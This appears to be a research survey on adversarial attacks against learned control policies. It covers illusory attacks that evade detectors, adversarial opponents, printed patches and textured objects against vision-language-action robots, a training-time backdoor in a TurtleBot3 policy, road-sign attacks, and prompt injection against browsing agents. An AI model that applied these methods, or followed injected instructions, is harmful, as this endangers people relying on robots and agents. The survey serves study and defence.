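A more careful attacker always lies when the state is A but only half the time when it is B. The victim then sees B in 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 of episodes, exactly as often as it would without an attack. The victim's return is 1/6, so the attacker gives up some of the damage to avoid detection.

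The "perfect" attack, one of two kinds built for longer tasks, starts by showing the victim the mirror image of the true starting position. If the pole leans left, the victim sees it lean right. A simulator then works out how this false pole would respond to each of the victim's actions, and the victim sees the result. The victim is in effect controlling the simulated pole while the real one falls over.

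The other kind of attacker learns by trial and error to cause damage without breaking the pattern. It receives a penalty λ for false observations that differ from what the simulator predicts. After each round of training, the penalty changes according to

λ ← max(λ + α(KL − d), 0),

where α is a small step size. The penalty grows while the attack is too detectable and shrinks when the attacker has room to spare.

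Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the attacks on four simulated control tasks, with 200 episodes for each of five random seeds. The victim's detector added up signs of abnormal behaviour over time, and the researchers set it to raise a false alarm in about 3% of normal episodes. For comparison, they trained an ordinary attacker that had no reason to avoid detection. The table gives the victim's average reward, with the share of episodes that the detector flagged in brackets:

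| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

The ordinary and learned illusory attacks had a budget of 0.2 for the total size of the change at each step. At a budget of 0.05, the detector still caught the ordinary attack in 76% to 100% of episodes, but caught the learned illusory attack in at most 1.5%. Making the perturbations smaller therefore helped the ordinary attacker much less than making them consistent would have.

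Ordinary attacks usually did more damage than the perfect attack, but that matters less if a machine can stop safely once it detects an attack. The ordinary attacks scored close to zero when flagged episodes counted as failures for the attacker. The perfect attack's effect varied widely between tasks, removing almost all of the reward in HalfCheetah but only 29% in Hopper.

Neither illusory attack computes a gradient through the victim's network. The perfect attack needs an accurate simulator and the ability to replace every observation. The learned attack trains against the victim's policy for four million steps, but it needs only the policy's actions, not its weights. These experiments are good evidence that an attacker could hide false observations, but the attacker would not need white-box access to do so.

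The tests also favoured the attacker. The researchers adjusted the learned attack to the detector's sensitivity in each task, which a real attacker might not know. Each observation contains at most 17 numbers, and producing a consistent false camera image would probably be much harder. The detector could rely only on observations that the attacker controlled, so one independent sensor might have exposed the deception.

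Franzmeyer and colleagues also asked ten university students to watch short clips of CartPole and Pendulum. The students first saw a normal example of each task, then judged whether the system in each clip was the same. They called 34% of the normal clips and 32% of the illusory ones suspicious, compared with 81% and 83% for the two ordinary attacks. The difference between normal and illusory clips was not statistically significant, but a study of ten people could easily miss a moderate one. The CartPole clips lasted only ten frames. The students saw what the agent saw, whereas an operator next to a real robot would see the pole fall.

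### What documented attackers do

Reports of past attacks are more direct evidence of whether attackers use gradients. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for such evidence and concluded, in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, that attackers mostly rely on simple tactics. At a research seminar that summer, several participants from industry had likewise said that "real attackers guess".

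Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company that used deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the company's detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the rest and found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

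This evidence may miss some attacks, since a successful and well-hidden one might never reach a public database. The phishing sample also contained only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any page that made the detector confidently wrong, as a good gradient attack should. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove their claim. Their cases come from phishing and spam, where attackers write the whole input themselves. Altering a robot's observations is much harder, so the lack of gradient attacks in phishing and spam is some reason to expect even fewer against robots.

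Their description of Facebook's spam filter suggests why computing gradients may not be worth the trouble. The filter has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. A spammer has to get past all of them, so a perturbation that fools one network might not get the message through. The early layers block attackers who submit large numbers of test messages. The system also delays its response, which makes it harder for spammers to learn what triggered it.

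A 2021 contest showed that skilled attackers can do well without an algorithm. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few attempts as possible. The winners used 320 attempts and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-placed team was the first to submit its solution and the winners were the last, so a criminal who values time might prefer the third-placed team's attack.

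More recent papers repeat the claim without adding a documented attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against software that detects network intrusions, because outsiders can't read the detector's gradients or easily query it, and because dependencies between the features of network traffic restrict what an attacker can change. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for how real attackers behave, so it does not independently confirm their finding. The argument also favours the paper's own proposal, which avoids resource-intensive defences.

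*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) comes closer to contradicting them, because it used gradients to attack a detector in use. But the attackers were researchers, and the paper notes that a criminal might make random changes and keep the ones that work. It treats this as much the same procedure, with random choices in place of gradients. In that case, gradients reduce the number of attempts needed, which matters more when each attempt is difficult or risky. Random trials may be easy for someone testing malware on their own computer, but they are riskier on a robot that an operator is watching, unless the attacker has a copy of the policy to practise on.

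### When stealth is worth the cost

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend judging attacks by their cost, including the attacker's time. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability s and is then worth V to the attacker. It costs c to prepare and carry out, and with probability q the attacker is caught and loses L. The expected payoff is

sV − c − qL.

Let D stand for direct sabotage and P for an attack with small perturbations. The perturbation attack is the better choice only if

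(q_D − q_P)L > (c_P − c_D) + (s_D − s_P)V.

An attacker has reason to choose the perturbation attack over an alternative if being harder to catch is worth more than the attack's extra cost plus the loss from a lower chance of success.

For example, success might be worth 100 units to the attacker. Direct sabotage might take 5 units to carry out, work 95% of the time and lead to capture 60% of the time, while the perturbation attack might take 30 units, work 60% of the time and lead to capture 20% of the time. The perturbation attack then takes 25 more units and gives up 35 units of expected success, a total disadvantage of 60. If capture would be a loss of 100 units, the lower risk of capture is worth 40, so direct sabotage is the better choice. If capture would be a loss of 200, the lower risk is worth 80 and the perturbation attack is better.

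A thief who wants a delivery robot to stop once has little use for a hidden attack, since the owner will soon notice the missing cargo. Stealth matters more to someone who wants a factory's robots to make slightly faulty parts for months, or a competitor's vehicle to crash in ways that look like design flaws. Even these attackers might choose replayed recordings or illusory attacks over small perturbations, since those methods may hide the tampering at least as well without requiring the policy's weights.

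## Attackers who control only part of the agent's surroundings

An attacker who cannot get into a robot's computer may still be able to leave an object in front of its camera, move another machine near it or post text on a page that it reads. An intruder who controls the motors has little reason to tamper with the robot's observations, but this attacker can only influence the robot through them. They also have much less control over those observations than the attacker in the Atari experiments. A pattern painted on a road, for example, has to work in every view without changing, and the attacker cannot alter the rest of the observation.

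### One pattern for many views

Researchers usually choose a printed pattern p by looking for the one that maximises the average of

L( π( x ⊕ T(p) ) ).

Here T randomly changes the pattern's apparent position, size, angle and brightness, x ⊕ T(p) is the camera image x with the changed pattern pasted in, and L measures how badly the policy behaves. The average covers many images and many versions of T.

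An attacker using a sticker is limited to a single pattern, but the sticker can differ from the wall behind it as strongly as the ink allows. In the weighted sum used earlier, with equal weights, the largest possible effect is proportional to the share of inputs changed times the size of each change. Changing a whole image by 4/255 gives 1 × 0.016 = 0.016. A patch that covers 5% of the image and changes each value by half its range gives 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the patch could do more damage than faint noise over the whole image.

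The attacker loses much of this advantage when the patch moves in the image, because each of its values is then multiplied by a different weight. A value that helped the attack in one view may hinder it in the next. Suppose a patch of 42 × 42 pixels in three colours, or 5,292 values, has to work in 100 views whose weights are unrelated. The best single pattern keeps only about 8% of the effect that a new pattern for each view would have. That is still about six times the typical effect of a random pattern. The loss should be smaller for a real robot, because its successive views resemble each other.

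### Opponents that win by falling over

An attacker who controls another agent has more freedom than one who places a sticker, because the agent can react to the victim. Gleave and colleagues tested this with pairs of simulated robots. The victims were policies that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning against earlier versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1,360 million steps. Gleave and colleagues trained a new opponent against each victim for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. This took about eight hours on four processor cores.

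The victim's policy stayed fixed, which turned the attack into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The next state depends on the current state s and both agents' actions, but the victim's action a_v always comes from the same policy π_v. The attacker can therefore treat the victim as part of the environment:

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_v), with a_v ~ π_v(· | s),

where a_α is the opponent's action, T gives the probabilities of the next state, and T_α gives them as the attacker meets them. The attacker needs to play many games against the victim but does not need its weights.

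In the game You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid tries to run past another to a finish line. An ordinary opponent won 47% of games, while the adversarial opponent won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To check that the opponent won through what the runner saw, the researchers replaced the runner's readings of the opponent's position with fixed values from a typical start. These were the opponent's win rates:

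| Opponent | Runner sees the opponent's position | Runner receives fixed values instead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Masking the opponent in the runner's observations removed almost all of the adversary's advantage. But masking would be a poor defence, because the masked runner did much worse against an ordinary opponent. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with more information, since it could ignore whatever did not help.

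Strange behaviour alone does not explain the adversary's success. In You Shall Not Pass, an opponent that moved at random and one that did not move each won less than 1% of games, even though the random opponent produced activity in the victim's network that was almost as unusual as the adversary's. In a penalty shoot-out between humanoids, however, the random and motionless opponents won 30% to 50% of the time, so part of the adversary's success in that game may have needed no training.

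The attack did not work well against every victim or with every type of robot. In sumo wrestling between humanoids, a player that falls over loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, a lower share than ordinary opponents won. It also did poorly when four-legged robots replaced the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the adversary controls fewer of the victim's inputs (15 joint positions instead of 24), but a four-legged robot is probably also harder to topple.

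Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first one had, by lying where the runner would trip over it. The extra training seems to have fixed the runner's confusion but not its weakness against physical obstruction.

To train, an attacker would in practice need a simulator and a copy of the victim or a close substitute. At 50 decisions a second, 20 million training steps on a physical robot would take more than four and a half days without a break, and the victim would fall over thousands of times.

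### A policy that sees twelve numbers

In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) asked whether such attacks still work when the policy has few inputs and perfect information. In their simulation, a robot carries two boxes to a cart while a person walks about on the other side of a road that neither may cross. The policy receives twelve exact numbers, which give the positions of the robot, person, boxes and cart, and how many boxes the robot and the person are each holding. The person can't help or obstruct the robot, so a good policy would ignore the person.

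Lim and Soh trained five robots by reinforcement learning alongside a person who moved at random. All five scored close to the maximum of 6 points. The researchers then trained three adversarial "people" against each robot, for as many steps as they had trained the robot. The attack therefore required far more training, relative to the victim's, than the one on the humanoids.

The adversaries cut mean returns by up to 126%. The drop can exceed 100% because scores can be negative. The robot loses 0.005 points at every step, so it scores −2.5 if it does nothing for a full 500-step episode. Typically, the person loitered near the edge of the map and the robot stopped moving.

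Some of these adversaries also worked against robots they had not been trained on. One lowered such a robot's mean return by 6.05 points, and in one case an adversary trained on a different robot did more damage than those trained on the victim. An attacker who could train a similar robot might therefore not need access to the real one.

The person's position is only two numbers, so this kind of attack doesn't require controlling many inputs. A gap in the robots' training seems a better explanation. During training, the randomly moving person had covered only part of their side of the road. Lim and Soh trained new robots with a person who walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps at a time and so covered more ground. The new robots' mean returns stayed between 5.27 and 5.60 with every person tested.

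That remedy was easy on a small map with one pedestrian, but Lim and Soh warn that covering the possibilities so thoroughly may be infeasible in more complex settings. Unfamiliarity also doesn't explain everything, since the humanoid runner coped well with unfamiliar opponents that moved at random.

### Printed patches and a textured ball

Most of the recent evidence from physical robots concerns VLAs, which mostly learn from demonstrations. Wang, Han and colleagues attacked OpenVLA with a printed patch. They assume an attacker with what they call partial access, who can query the model and use internal information from it but can't alter it or command the arm. The method uses the model's gradients and its attention maps, which show how strongly the model links each word of the instruction to each part of the image. An attacker would therefore in practice want a copy of the model, and anyone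 can download OpenVLA.

The attacker sees only the beginning of a task and has to choose one patch for the rest of it. In simulation, OpenVLA failed 81.0% of tasks when the attacker had seen 30 frames and 58.7% when they had seen 10. Compressing the images lowered the 30-frame failure rate only to 79.2%, and blurring them lowered it only to 80.2%. Image processing that would erase a faint perturbation may therefore do little against a patch.

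These rates include tasks that the robot would have failed anyway. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured a 23.5% failure rate for OpenVLA on the same four groups of tasks when no patch was present.

Wang, Han and colleagues then printed an 18 cm square patch and mounted it facing the camera above a real robot arm. Over 50 trials for each condition, the patch reduced the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. The physical tasks differed from the simulated ones, so these figures do not show how much of the effect was lost outside simulation. The researchers also did not report testing an ordinary picture of the same size, so part of the drop may come from having a large, unfamiliar object in view.

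This test also differs from a real attack in its timing. Computing a patch took about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, and the attacker would still have to print and mount it. By then, the robot might have finished the task. A real attacker would probably have to use images from an earlier run.

#### The same tasks in simulation and on a robot

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct comparison in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*. They placed a ball with a 3 cm radius and a specially designed texture near a two-armed robot. Their attacker used only the outputs, not the weights, of two VLAs, π0 and RDT.

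The search estimated the gradient by changing every value in the texture at random, running the task, and then running it again with the sign of every change reversed. Each estimate took two runs. Changing one value at a time would have taken 98,304, two for each of the texture's 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 values. Changing all the values at once makes the estimates much noisier, and the whole search took about a week on one graphics processor.

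Yang and colleagues tested the ball on five tasks both in simulation and on a physical robot. The simulated results below are for an uncluttered table, and all rates are averages over the five tasks:

| Model and setting | Success without the ball | Success with the ball | Drop in percentage points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, simulation | 58.0% | 26.6% | 31.4 | 54% |
| RDT, physical robot | 43.2% | 17.6% | 25.6 | 59% |
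| π0, simulation | 75.8% | 37.2% | 38.6 | 51% |
| π0, physical robot | 60.2% | 28.4% | 31.8 | 53% |

Yang and colleagues report that the attack kept 81.4% of its effect on RDT and 82.2% on π0 when they moved to the physical robot. They measure the effect as the drop in success rate, in percentage points. But the physical robot also succeeded less often without the ball, so it had fewer successes to lose. The ball prevented a slightly larger share of successes on the physical robot than in simulation, though the paper does not say how many physical trials this is based on.

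The attack weakened when fewer of the robot's three cameras could see the ball. In simulation, RDT's success rate across 13 tasks fell by 32.3 points when all three cameras saw the ball, by 26.1 with two and by 15.8 with one. The wrist cameras mattered more than the overhead one. A robot with several cameras is thus harder to disrupt with one object, but affecting a single camera still caused many failures.

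The researchers give no results for an ordinary ball, but they tried textures designed for only one of the attack's aims. The weakest of these lowered RDT's success rate by 8.2 points on the uncluttered table. If a plain ball is no more distracting than a ball with that texture, its presence alone explains at most about a quarter of the drop caused by the full attack.

#### How much comes from the pattern

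Han and colleagues included the control that the other two studies lack. They placed an ordinary picture in the robot's view as well as adversarial ones, which they designed to look like natural images. The table gives failure rates in simulation, averaged over four groups of tasks:

| Patch | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary picture | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| Earlier method, adapted to use only the model's actions | 42.3% | 31.3% |
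| New method, using only the model's actions | 86.0% | 100% |
| New method, using the weights | 100% | 100% |

Against OpenVLA, the adapted earlier method did only slightly better than an ordinary picture used as a control. Without that control, its 42.3% would have looked like a moderately successful attack. The new method did far more damage than the picture, so most of that damage came from the pattern.

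Withholding the weights did not prevent the attack, but it meant the attacker needed many queries. The attacker improved each patch 100 times, using 2,048 queries each time, or 204,800 queries per patch. Running that many queries is easy on a private copy of a public model, but a company that offers its model only as an online service could limit or notice them.

The paper also reports results labelled "physical", with an average failure rate of 86.6% for one earlier white-box method and 79.3% for the new query-only method. For these results, the researchers designed the patches using a model trained on recordings of real robots, but tested them in simulation. In a separate demonstration, a real arm putting a slice of bread into a basket stopped when it was shown the printed patch, carried on when the patch was removed and stopped again when it was put back. This shows that the effect can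 occur on hardware, but the paper gives no success rate for it.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) also offers little physical evidence. It reports that its patch made a real robot fail in every test, although the attacker had no access to the robot's model. However, it describes these tests as qualitative, and it ran only three trials with the patch in different positions. Han and colleagues tried the same method on π0-FAST in simulation and measured a failure rate of 26.0%, compared with 20.8% for an ordinary picture.

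*When Robots Obey the Patch* also gives reasons to expect weaker effects on hardware. A real robot's software smooths its path, and its mechanics can absorb some wrong decisions, whereas a simulated arm follows the model's output almost directly. This is plausible, but the results for the textured ball suggest that an attack can be almost as effective on hardware as in simulation.

#### Making the robot do something else

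An attacker may want the robot to do a particular wrong thing, which is harder than making it fail. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), a small robot arm was told to pick up a toy bee. With a printed patch on the wall, it picked up a watch instead in 8 of 15 trials. A simpler attack made it do so in 4 of 15. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26), so 15 trials per attack are too few to show which is better.

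The patches transferred poorly to other variants of a model called InstructVLA, succeeding at most 12.0% of the time. An attacker who wants a specific action probably needs a closer match to the victim's model than one who only wants the task to fail.

*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) presents a reusable patch meant to make the robot fail to handle any object an attacker chooses to place the patch with. The attacker would not have to design a new texture for each object.

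Some patches may not require gradients from a model or queries to it. *VLA-Hijack* reports that a plain picture of a robot arm did more harm than several carefully optimised patches when tested on models other than the ones used to design those patches. It attributes this to a VLA's need to locate its own arm in the image before planning a movement, since the picture gives it a false arm. If so, an attacker could get part of the effect by printing a photograph.

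### A patch that the policy learned to obey

Huang, Ye and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a physical robot, the TurtleBot3. During training, they planted a hidden response, known as a backdoor. The robot drives normally until it sees a printed patch on the floor, then turns left, turns right, drives straight ahead or stops, depending on what the attacker chose. This attack requires tampering with the training, unlike the patch attacks on VLAs.

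The patch fills 16 × 16 pixels of the policy's 84 × 84 image, so the attacker controls 768 of the policy's 21,204 inputs, or 3.6%. The lidar distances change as the robot moves, so the policy may receive the same patch with very different distances. A response it learned for one combination may not occur with another.

Huang, Ye and colleagues tried to solve this by training the policy with a varied family of patches instead of a single one. They then printed one patch from that family for the real tests. These are the results for a policy trained with the PPO algorithm:

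| How the attacker trained the response | Robot obeyed the patch | Robot completed its task without the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Varied patches, with simulated changes in size and lighting | 83.5% | 89.1% |
| Varied patches, without those changes | 56.7% | 88.5% |
| One fixed patch, with those changes | 43.4% | 86.0% |

A policy without a backdoor completed its task in 91.1% of trials, so ordinary testing would probably not reveal the tampering. The full method also worked on a policy trained with another algorithm, TRPO, with a success rate of 76.3%.

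The researchers argue that the improvement occurs because varied patches make the response less sensitive to lidar readings, which the attacker does not control. Their results fit this explanation but do not rule out another. Varied patches could also help the policy recognise a printed pattern under different lighting or from a different angle. A test that kept the lidar readings constant could separate the two effects.

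The attacker also needs more access to the training than the paper suggests. The paper describes an attacker who can only add images of the patch to a small share of the training data, 5% in the main experiment. But the training procedure also includes an update that pushes the policy towards the attacker's chosen action whenever the patch appears, so the attacker must control the training software as well as some of the data. An insider or a supplier of trained policies might have that control, but a visitor with a printed patch would not. The 83.5% success rate therefore doesn't predict how a patch would affect a policy that nobody had tampered with.

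### Road signs and commercial cars

Researchers have tested printed attacks on commercial cars as well as on research models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial classification system. The researchers printed altered speed-limit signs without using the internals of the car's system, and the signs consistently fooled the system in real driving conditions.

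Later, larger tests suggest that such results do not generalise well. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested attacks from earlier academic papers against several commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but across all the systems, the attacks overall succeeded much less often than the researchers had expected from those papers.

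One likely reason is a feature that the paper calls spatial memorization, in which a car remembers a sign after detecting it. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a sticker hides a stop sign in 90% of camera frames, each frame is independent, and one clear frame is enough for the car to remember the sign. Over 20 frames, the chance that the car never detects it is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

The same memory could help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. If a false sign fools the system in 5% of frames, the chance of at least one detection in 20 frames is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Real frames are not independent, and a car may require several detections before it remembers a sign. Still, a success rate per frame on a research model can predict success in a car poorly. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* proposes new measures of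 success that account for this memory.

A sign recogniser also differs from a policy because it only labels what the camera sees, as did the lane-recognition network that Tencent Keen Security Lab attacked in a Tesla. Fooling a sign recogniser may therefore change the speed limit on the dashboard without changing how the car drives.

Among the systems in these studies, the ones that researchers attacked most convincingly in the physical world did not learn by reinforcement learning:

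| System | How it learned | Where researchers tested the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids attacked by Gleave and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Simulation |
| Box-carrying robots attacked by Lim and Soh | Reinforcement learning | Simulation |
| TurtleBot3 attacked by Huang, Ye and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, with tampering | Physical robot |
| OpenVLA, π0 and RDT | Mainly imitation of demonstrations | Simulation and physical robots |
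| Commercial sign recognition | Learning to label images | Physical cars |

The results for VLAs are probably still relevant to policies trained by reinforcement learning on camera images, since both use neural networks to turn images into actions, but it is unclear how closely the success rates would match. A policy that learns by trial and error makes mistakes during training and can learn to recover from them. A policy that only imitates successful demonstrations has fewer chances to learn this, so it might recover less well when a patch pushes it off course.

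### Web pages and screens

A software agent that uses a web browser faces a similar attacker. Someone who posts a product review or buys an advertisement controls part of a page, but not the user's request or the rest of the screen. They could add an adversarial image, the equivalent of a printed patch. They could also write a sentence telling the agent to do something other than what the user asked, which security researchers call prompt injection.

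Injected text can work because a language model receives the user's request and the page's contents in the same input, and may treat a sentence on the page as an instruction. The attacker does not need the model's weights or a surrogate model. The text keeps its meaning when the browser resizes or moves it, and any model that can read it could in principle follow it. This makes text much easier to use than an image against a closed model, whose developer does not publish the weights.

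An adversarial image has to still work after the same resizing, and its effect depends on how a particular model processes pixels. In the robot experiments, Han and colleagues needed 204,800 queries to make a patch without using the weights, and the task-redirection patches rarely worked even on variants of the same model. Robots and web browsers differ too much for these figures to predict success rates for software agents, but the results suggest that an attacker with only a closed model to work on would try text first.

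An image could still be useful to an attacker who expects the page to be checked, because a person or a text filter might catch a suspicious sentence but miss a slightly altered photograph. But the image would not affect an agent that reads only the page's text.

Developers train their models to ignore injected instructions and publish some test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. A low success rate in these tests can be misleading if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. Someone who can post on many pages, or whose page many agents visit, may get that many attempts with little effort, while someone trying to stop one robot with a printed patch usually can't.

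## What a white-box attack shows about a policy's brittleness

Researchers can learn something about a policy from a white-box attack even if nobody could carry out the attack against a real machine. Gilmer and colleagues noted that much of the early work on small perturbations had no security motive. How much researchers learn depends on what they can prove with the attack, and on whether policies that fail under attack also fail in ordinary use.

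### Ceilings and floors

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave a mathematical description of this kind of test. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Their state-adversarial version adds an adversary ν, which replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), before the policy sees it. The policy acts on the false state, but the environment responds from the true one:

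a ~ π(· | ν(s)), s′ ~ p(· | s, a).

The adversary has to choose ν(s) from a set B(s) of states close to s.

Zhang and colleagues also use this adversary to model sensor error, with ν(s) as the worst reading an imperfect sensor could give and B(s) as the sensor's margin of error. In their example, a car plans its route from a GPS position, and an unsafe policy may drive it into a wall if the position is slightly wrong. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), applies the model to both natural and adversarial sensor noise.

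For a fixed policy, the worst-case value of a state is

V*(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) ],

where R is the reward and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. At every state, the adversary picks the false state that leads to the lowest total of immediate and later rewards. Solving this exactly is practical only for small problems, so researchers have to approach the worst case from above and below.

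Let J(ν) be the policy's average return under a particular attack, and J* its return under the worst attack the budget allows. Since J* is the lowest of all these returns,

J* ≤ J(ν) for every attack ν within the budget.

Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case return. A damaging attack gives a low bound and proves that harmful inputs exist within the budget. When an attack does no damage, the bound is close to the normal return, and the worst case could be anywhere below it.

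The results that Zhang and colleagues report for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, show how misleading a failed attack can be. No attack changed any input by more than 0.05, and each result is an average over 50 episodes:

| Attack | Average return |
|---|---|
| None | 4,620 |
| Random noise | 4,480 |
| Guided by the value estimates from the policy's own training | 4,589 |
| Largest change in action | 4,469 |
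| Guided by newly trained value estimates | 914 |

If the researchers had left out the last attack, the policy would have seemed almost immune. For that attack, they trained a new network to estimate how good each action is when the policy stays fixed. They penalised estimates that changed sharply when the action changed slightly, which gave the attack a more reliable direction to follow.

Proving a lower bound on a policy's robustness is called certification. Software calculates a range that contains each action's estimated value under every permitted perturbation. If each input can change by at most ε, a weighted sum of the inputs stays within w·x ± ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), and the software carries such ranges through the network layer by layer. If the chosen action's value must stay between 4.8 and 5.2, and every other action's value must stay below 4.5, no permitted perturbation can change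 the choice. If the ranges overlap, the proof fails, but the action may still be safe, because the calculated ranges are usually wider than the range of values the network can produce.

Zhang and colleagues give an example from Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. One of their specially trained agents kept its full score of 21 under an attack that took ten gradient steps and could change each pixel by one grey level. However, the certification software could not guarantee any of the agent's actions, so its worst-case score could be anything from −21 to 21. An ordinary agent fell from 21 to −21 under the same attack, and this is known to be its worst case because no lower score is possible.

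If the software certifies every action in an episode, no attack within the budget could have changed that episode. A single uncertified action breaks the guarantee, because a different action at that step could lead to situations that the software never checked. Certifying 98% of actions therefore doesn't guarantee 98% of the return.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a general limit on the damage. Let D be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any permitted perturbation can cause, measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The loss in value is then at most αD, with

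α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (largest possible reward).

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802. The total discounted reward can't exceed 100, so the limit is informative only if D is below about 0.5%. Few policies are likely to be that steady. Zhang and colleagues used the result mainly to justify training policies whose action probabilities change little under perturbation.

A policy can have a low worst-case return because the attack hides information that any policy would need. Suppose a car's GPS can be wrong by 5 metres and the car is driving 3 metres from a wall. The same reading could then come from a car that should keep going or from one that is about to hit the wall, and no policy that relies on this reading alone can be right in both cases. A failed test is therefore evidence of brittleness only if the attack budget is small enough that the right action stays the same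 throughout B(s).

### Why random noise misses these inputs

Developers routinely test policies with random sensor noise, and the weighted sum shows why this can miss what an attack finds. The worst perturbation changes the sum by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), as in the derivation of the fast gradient sign method. Suppose instead that noise raises or lowers each input by ε at random, independently of the others. Input i then adds either +εwᵢ or −εwᵢ, which averages zero and has a variance of ε²wᵢ². The variances of independent terms add up, so the standard deviation of the whole change is

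ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²),

or ε times the Euclidean length of w. The worst change is larger than this typical random change by a factor of

(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) / √(w₁² + … + wₙ²).

With equal weights, this is √n, the same factor as before, which is 168 for an Atari agent and about 7 for a walking controller with 48 inputs. If a single weight dominates, the factor is close to 1 and random noise is almost as harmful as an attack. Some controllers fail under random noise, as Fan and colleagues found with their simulated drones.

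The factor understates how rarely noise comes close to the worst case. If all inputs have equal weight, at least three quarters of them have to move the right way for noise to have at least half the worst effect in a given direction. For 48 inputs, the chance is about 1 in 2,800, the same as getting at least 36 heads in 48 coin tosses. At 50 decisions a second, this would happen roughly once a minute. For the Atari agent, the chance is less than 1 in 10¹⁵⁰⁰, so no amount of random testing would find such an input.

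A walking robot can usually recover from one bad decision a minute. An attack can push it the same way for ten decisions in a row, which independent noise would almost never do. The weighted sum doesn't capture this effect because it describes only a single decision. Walker2d has only 17 inputs, which limits the factor for one decision to √17, or about 4. But the strongest attack reduced the policy's return by roughly 27 times as much as random noise did, and errors that build up over many steps probably explain much of the difference.

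The weighted sum also assumes that the weights are the same for every input. A neural network's gradient changes with the input, so a step that looks harmful based on the initial gradient may have no effect. This is one reason an attack can fail against a brittle policy. Return is also not proportional to the change in action. A robot may tolerate small errors with no loss of return, then fall over once they pass some threshold.

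Real sensor errors are often not independent. If the lights dim, every pixel gets darker together, and the output changes by

b(w₁ + … + wₙ),

where b is the change in brightness. The positive and negative weights may cancel, leaving almost no effect. If most of the weights have the same sign, the effect is close to the worst possible for a change of that size. Natural errors can therefore be far more harmful than independent noise, and a test that uses only independent noise would miss this too.

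### Toppling a walking robot with realistic errors

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether errors of a realistic size could topple ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They attacked a walking controller trained by reinforcement learning. It had rarely failed in the field and had helped a team win DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a competition in underground environments.

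Their attack did not use the controller's gradients. They trained a second network by reinforcement learning, with the robot and its controller as the environment. This adversary received the same observations as the controller and chose a new disturbance 50 times a second. It could change the following:

| What the adversary changed | Limit |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards or backwards and sideways | ±0.5 m/s |
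| Commanded turning rate | ±0.5 rad/s |
| The robot's estimate of its own tilt (roll and pitch) | ±3° |
| Forces on the feet | ±15 N |

The researchers chose these limits from experience with robots in the field. They left the joint measurements unchanged because modern joint sensors are very accurate. Tilt estimates are less reliable. On a flat indoor floor, the researchers found errors of up to almost 3° compared with motion-capture measurements, and errors tend to be larger on rough or slippery ground.

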